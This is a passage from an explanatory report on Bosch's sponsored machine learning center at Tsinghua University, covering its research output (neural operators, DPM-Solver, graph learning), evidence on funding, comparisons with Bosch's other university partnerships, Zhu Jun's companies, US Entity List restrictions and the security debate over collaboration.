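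The acknowledgements in the hard-constraint and GNOT papers list Chinese public grants and Tsinghua funds, but not Bosch. Bosch presumably contributed Cheng's working time, which funding acknowledgements do not normally mention.

### Physics-based learning in 2025 and 2026

Newer neural operators are often compared with GNOT, including in *Geometry Aware Operator Transformer as an Efficient and Accurate Neural Surrogate* (2025), *DyMixOp* (2025) and *From Complex Dynamics to DynFormer* (2026). *DyMixOp* describes GNOT as a "representative baseline". Because GNOT's attention used a lot of memory, the study had it predict all the time steps at once instead of one after another.

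In their survey, Zhang and colleagues write that neural operators are 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional solvers, with comparable accuracy, when an engineer needs many solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the survey, and the human authors checked the references. The speedup is most relevant to a company that tests many similar designs, because it can spread the cost of the training simulations across them. The survey lists complex shapes and problems unlike the training data among the main unsolved difficulties, and new industrial designs often involve both.

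Neural operators are already used outside the center's subjects. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), from a doctoral course in Italy, cover weather forecasting, oil reservoir simulation, and "foundation models" for partial differential equations (PDEs), which researchers train on many kinds of equation at once. Bosch has stayed interested in PDEs, judging by its 2025 job advert for work on them.

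### Faster image generation

Probabilistic deep learning is the first topic on Bosch's list, and Zhu's group has published influential work on it under the center's name. In *DPM-Solver* (2022), Lu, Zhou and colleagues made diffusion models much faster. These models are probabilistic because they learn a distribution over possible images and draw new ones from it. The published version lists the center as an affiliation but has no Bosch author and does not mention Bosch in its acknowledgements.

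A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ increases, the noise obscures more of the image. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To create a new image, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it. Each step requires running a large network, and the original methods needed hundreds or thousands of steps.

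The noise removal can also follow an ordinary differential equation, which describes a smooth path from noise to image. General-purpose software can solve such equations, but it approximates everything, including parts with a known solution. Lu and colleagues worked out those parts exactly. With $\lambda = \log(\alpha/\sigma)$, a measure of how much image there is relative to noise, the step from time $s$ to a less noisy time $t$ becomes

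$$x_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}x_s - \alpha_t\int_{\lambda_s}^{\lambda_t} e^{-\lambda}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_\lambda, \lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The first term rescales the current image by a known amount. Only the network's estimate $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ inside the integral needs approximating. The simplest version of DPM-Solver treats this estimate as constant during a step and is identical to DDIM, an existing fast method. The second- and third-order versions also account for how the estimate changes. They run the network two or three times per step but can take much larger steps. When limited to ten network runs, DPM-Solver takes three third-order steps and one first-order step.

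The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs also used in the group's robustness research, DPM-Solver had an FID of 4.70 after 10 runs of the network and 2.87 after 20. Across several datasets, it was 4 to 16 times faster than the best previous methods that needed no extra training.

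DPM-Solver's advantage is greatest with few steps. With 12 runs, the third-order version had an FID of 6.03, against 48.75 for a standard third-order solver. With 48 runs, the scores were 2.65 and 4.12, and rewriting the equation in terms of $\lambda$ improved the standard solver's score to 2.69. The paper described diffusion models as still too slow for real-time use.

In *DPM-Solver++* (2022), the same six researchers adapted the method for guided generation, where a text prompt or category steers the image. In *DPM-Solver-v3* (2023), Zheng, Lu and colleagues improved it further using statistics from the trained model. Both papers name the center, and the later one also lists Zhu at Shengshu Technology, a video-generation company.

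### Jie Tang's work with Bosch

Tang, the other Tsinghua professor whom Bosch names as a partner, has written papers with Evgeny Kharlamov of BCAI on data organized as networks. *SelfKG* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) matches entries in different knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. Most methods learn from known matches, but SelfKG learns only by pushing different entries apart. It ranked the right match first for 98% to 100% of entries in two tests within a single language, and for 74.5% between Chinese and English, where the best method trained on known matches reached 96.8%. *GRAND+* (Feng, Dong and colleagues, 2022) classifies items in a network when only a few have labels. On a network of 12.4 million research papers, one version was 77.8% accurate in about eight minutes, compared with 72.9% in about seven for the fastest earlier method. Both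 papers acknowledge funding from the center but do not list it as an affiliation, the reverse of the two physics papers with Cheng. Tang and Kharlamov also co-wrote GRAND+'s forerunner, *Graph Random Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020), which appeared two months after the center opened, so their collaboration may be older than the center.

### Explainability and use inside Bosch

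None of these papers focuses on explainable machine learning, another topic on Bosch's list, though the center may have published other work on it. The physics-based methods are only loosely related to explainability. A hard constraint guarantees that a prediction is correct at the boundary, but it does not explain the network's other predictions.

It is also unclear whether any of this work has reached a Bosch factory or vehicle. Bosch Center for AI does not name a product or plant that uses the Tsinghua center's results. It describes some other partnerships in more practical terms. The one with TU Wien, for example, includes transferring applications into existing Bosch projects, while the Tsinghua center is for research and information exchange on the "fundamentals of Machine Learning for manufacturing at Bosch".

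The experiments with Cheng do not show whether Bosch uses this research, because they compare networks with simulations rather than with measurements from Bosch products. The code for GNOT, DPM-Solver, SelfKG and GRAND+ is public, so Bosch or its competitors could be using any of them without announcing it.

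## What the center shows about industry ties

Companies and university research groups can have at least five kinds of tie, and one does not imply another:

- The company sponsors a center, as Bosch does at Tsinghua.
- It donates money for a professor's chair, as Bosch did through Tsinghua's education foundation.
- It gives a grant for a research project, as Bosch did for Frank Hutter, a machine learning professor in Freiburg.
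- Its employees write papers with the group, as Ze Cheng did on physics-based methods.
- A professor co-founds the company, as Zhu did with the AI security company RealAI.

These ties give a company different amounts of influence. A Bosch employee who co-writes a paper helps decide what goes into it, while the donor of a chair normally has little say over what the professor studies. A professor who co-founds a company may have a personal financial interest in the results.

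### Did Bosch pay for the robustness research?

Bosch funds the center, and the group's robustness papers name the center, but this does not establish that Bosch funded the papers. The papers give good reason to doubt that authors name the center only on work it has paid for.

Dong and colleagues' 2021 study of memorization lists the same Tsinghua affiliations for six of its seven authors: the computer science department, the university's Institute for AI, the center and two other units. The seventh author was visiting from Carnegie Mellon. The shared affiliations show where the group belongs within the university and include nothing specific to this paper.

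The acknowledgements are more informative about funding than the affiliation line, which lists Bosch's center but not OPPO's. They list national and Beijing research funds, a Tsinghua institute, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute outside the university. They also list two corporate programs, the Tsinghua-Alibaba Joint Research Program and a joint research center with the phone maker OPPO, but not Bosch. Since the authors were willing to credit companies, the omission is fairly strong evidence that they did not regard Bosch as a sponsor of the paper.

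In their 2023 driving benchmark, Dong and colleagues also listed the center and a joint institute with the telecoms company China Mobile among their affiliations, but thanked neither company. Their funding came from national programs, Tsinghua units and the university's computing center, along with fellowships for Dong and a science award, the XPlorer Prize, for Zhu. By contrast, Tang and his co-authors thanked the center for funding two of their papers, so Tsinghua researchers at least sometimes credit its support.

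However, money for a center or a chair can pay for students, computers or travel that help with many papers, and authors may not credit it each time. Public grants usually come with a project number that authors are expected to cite, but a gift may not. Zhu's Bosch chair dates from 2022, so it could have supported him during the work on the 2023 paper, though not the 2021 one. The center's budget could have helped with both.

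The reply shows that Bosch may have contributed indirectly, but the same is true of everything the group wrote after March 2020, including work of no interest to Bosch. It is fair to say that Bosch supported the group during this research, but claiming that Bosch paid for the research would require better evidence, such as a project budget or an acknowledgement.

### Bosch's agreements with other universities

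Bosch had several academic partnerships before it signed with Tsinghua. The table compares four of them with the center's first term. The annual figures are simple averages, and those for Carnegie Mellon and Freiburg are counted from the start dates that the Bosch Center for AI gives.

| University | Main researcher | Sum | Term | Average per year | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | Over $8 million | 2018–2023 | $1.4 million | Robust deep learning |
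| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | €5.5 million | Ten years | €0.55 million | Reliable and comprehensible learning |
| Freiburg | Frank Hutter | €6.4 million | To end of 2022 | €1.6 million | Automated machine learning |
| Amsterdam | Max Welling | €3 million | Four years | €0.75 million | Deep learning |
| Tsinghua | Zhu Jun | CNY 50 million (about €6 million) | Five years | €1.2 million | Probabilistic and explainable learning, among others |

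The Tsinghua center is of ordinary size for Bosch. It costs more per year than the Amsterdam laboratory and less than the Freiburg project, though these costs are not directly comparable because salaries and student stipends differ between countries.

The chairs differ much more. According to Bosch's press release *Cyber Valley*, named after the AI research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen, the company's money brought Hein to Tübingen from Saarland University. His chair receives €550,000 a year. If Bosch's donation to Tsinghua covers two chairs for five years, each receives about €60,000 a year. Zhu had worked at Tsinghua for more than a decade when his chair began, so the donation probably supplements an existing post.

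Bosch is also closer to some of its other partners. Carnegie Mellon University announced in *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018) that Kolter would join Bosch as chief scientist in AI while remaining on the faculty, and would direct the research projects at the university that Bosch was paying for. Bosch planned a laboratory of up to 20 AI experts in the same city.

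Hutter consults for Bosch as Chief Expert for AutoML (automated machine learning, which reduces the expertise needed to build a model). But the University of Freiburg (2019) stated that he had designed the research program independently, and that the project would publish its findings and release them as open-source software. The grant was to create up to 12 doctoral positions. Bosch would then develop some of the findings for its own products. A company can evidently provide millions of euros without choosing the individual studies.

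The Amsterdam agreement has more in common with the arrangement in Beijing. Bosch's press release on the partnership, *Artificial intelligence*, describes funding for ten doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who would work closely with Bosch's researchers in Renningen. Bosch would also send staff to Amsterdam for joint projects. It extended that partnership too, in 2022.

Bosch Center for AI mentions Kolter's and Hutter's positions at Bosch on its page about these partnerships, but mentions none for Zhu or Tang. This suggests that Bosch has looser ties to its professors in Beijing than to those in Pittsburgh or Freiburg.

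Kolter, Hein and Zhu all work on robustness, and Bosch probably chose Kolter for that reason. The 2018 announcement highlights his work on methods that are provably resistant to adversarial attacks, and Christoph Peylo, then head of BCAI, spoke of developing "safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services". The evidence is weaker for Hein, because Bosch's announcement emphasizes reliability but gives an example about fairness, a system that doesn't discriminate between men and women who apply for loans.

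For Zhu, the evidence points the other way, because Bosch assigns robust deep learning to Carnegie Mellon. It could have listed the subject under Tsinghua too, as it lists meta-learning under both Freiburg and Tsinghua. Robustness was also a popular subject, so a company looking for leading machine learning researchers was likely to find several who worked on it.

Citations between the three groups don't show that Bosch coordinated them either. Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack, which Hein co-wrote, and cited Kolter's work on defenses with mathematical guarantees. But researchers with no connection to Bosch use AutoAttack too.

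### RealAI, Shengshu and Zhu's role in them

Zhu has closer ties to his own companies than to Bosch. Tsinghua University lists him as co-founder and chief scientist of RealAI since 2018, but that listing is a few years old, so his current role there is unconfirmed.

RealAI also appears on both robustness papers, but only next to the names of Dong and Zhu, so its listing is more informative about individual authors than the center's listing in a shared block. A company that sells AI security has an obvious interest in research on attacks and defenses, arguably a more direct one than Bosch's. But the papers do not acknowledge funding from RealAI either, and it would be wrong to apply a looser standard to RealAI than to Bosch.

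Zhu listed the video-generation company Shengshu Technology as an affiliation on DPM-Solver-v3. According to 钟 (2026), in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*, Baidu's venture fund, RealAI and the financial technology company Ant Group incubated Shengshu in March 2023. Zhu is its founder and chief scientist. His former doctoral student Bao Fan is chief technology officer, and Luo Yihang, who previously worked at ByteDance, is chief executive.

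Shengshu's main product is Vidu, which generates videos from text or images. In April 2026 the company also released Motubrain, a model for controlling robots. *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* (刘, 2026) reported that Shengshu raised $500 million, or about CNY 3.4 billion, in July. That round was more than 30 times the CNY 105 million that Bosch has apparently committed to Tsinghua for the center and the chairs. In August Shengshu was considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong that could raise another $500 million or more.

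Neither report mentions Bosch. 刘 reports that Alibaba Cloud led the previous round, in April, and names Baidu's fund among the other investors. Zhu is the only known link between Bosch and either company.

Even so, it is unclear whether Bosch has any rights to the architecture behind Shengshu's Vidu. The team developed that architecture, U-ViT, in September 2022, according to 钟. That was during the center's first term and six months before Shengshu existed. Bosch and Tsinghua have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which research counts as the center's or what rights Bosch has to it. If U-ViT was outside the agreement, Bosch would have no claim on it, even though the center's director led the group.

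### US export restrictions

Two organizations connected with the center's professors are on the US Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending these organizations goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a license. The rules also cover re-exports, so they can apply to a German company that passes on American technology.

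In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, added Zhipu AI, a language-model company that grew out of Tang's research group, and nine related companies to its Entity List. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) states that the companies advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It does not mention Tang. License applications face a "presumption of denial", so the US government will normally refuse them.

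Zhipu argued in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* that the listing lacked a factual basis and would make little difference because the company already had the core technology it needed. But MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage business confidence and cooperation with foreign partners.

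BAAI joined Zhipu on the Entity List in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and another Beijing organization of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernization, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes. The restrictions on BAAI are broader than those on Zhipu because they also cover certain products made outside the United States.

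Zhu became BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning in 2021, and Liu still described him as a chief scientist there in July 2026, more than a year after the listing. BAAI also helped fund the 2021 memorization study. The US government did not say which models or chips it meant, and nothing in the rule connects them with Zhu or his research.

Neither rule names Tsinghua University or the center. A listing does not automatically extend to other institutions where the listed organization's scientists work, so Bosch can fund a center directed by someone who also works for BAAI. But Bosch would have to be careful about sharing American technology with the center, because the transfer would need a license if BAAI were a party to it. Most of the center's known output is published papers and public code, which are generally outside US export controls.

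### Security concerns and the case for collaboration

Critics of research with Chinese universities worry about military use even when the partner is a civilian department. *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, an article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, reports that Tsinghua has at least eight defense laboratories, including one that works on air-to-air missiles. It also reports that in 2013 China's nuclear weapons program sponsored 40 of the university's doctoral students, who had to work for the program after graduating.

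The concern has grown since then. The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* reports that dozens of leading Chinese universities have deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms manufacturers, and ASPI raised its risk ratings to reflect this. However, these ratings describe whole universities, and a missile laboratory elsewhere on Tsinghua's campus does not show that Zhu's group does military work or passes on what it learns from Bosch.

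The debate in Germany has focused on how to manage such partnerships. *Academic Partnerships with China* (2024), a paper from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), starts from the German government's China strategy of July 2023 and calls for a "realistic approach" and an urgent re-evaluation of academic cooperation. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, treats AI as a test of whether Europe can keep the benefits of working with a leading country in the field while managing the ethical, human rights and security risks.

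German companies have continued to invest in Tsinghua. China Daily's *BMW, Tsinghua build research institute for mobility innovation* (2024) reported that in October 2024 BMW and Tsinghua opened a joint institute whose subjects include batteries, AI and links between vehicles and roads. Bosch renewed its own center a month later. Both decisions came more than a year after the government's strategy, which evidently did not deter either company.

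Supporters of collaboration argue that withdrawing also has drawbacks. *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors diplomatic restraint, points out that China now publishes almost twice as many scientific articles as the United States. It says cutting ties could deprive Americans of access to frontier research and make it harder to judge how advanced China is. The argument applies at least as well to a German company that wants to know what one of the world's best AI departments is doing.

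Issues in Science and Technology's *Balancing Research Security and Openness* objects to treating every Chinese researcher as a potential spy and recommends fair reviews of individual cases. A review of the Bosch center would have to consider the research itself, some of which could have military uses. Methods for predicting airflow over a wing could help design a drone as well as a civilian aircraft, and software that recognizes vehicles in bad weather could guide a weapon. But much of this research is public, so ending Bosch's involvement would not keep it from the Chinese military.

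Unpublished exchanges are harder to judge. In its advert for a model compression researcher, Bosch ties the joint work with university researchers to specific company needs, such as running vision-language models in cars. That describes knowledge flowing from the university to Bosch, which is presumably why Bosch pays for the center. A reviewer would also need to know what Bosch's staff share in return, including data, prototypes and product details, but neither partner has published this information.
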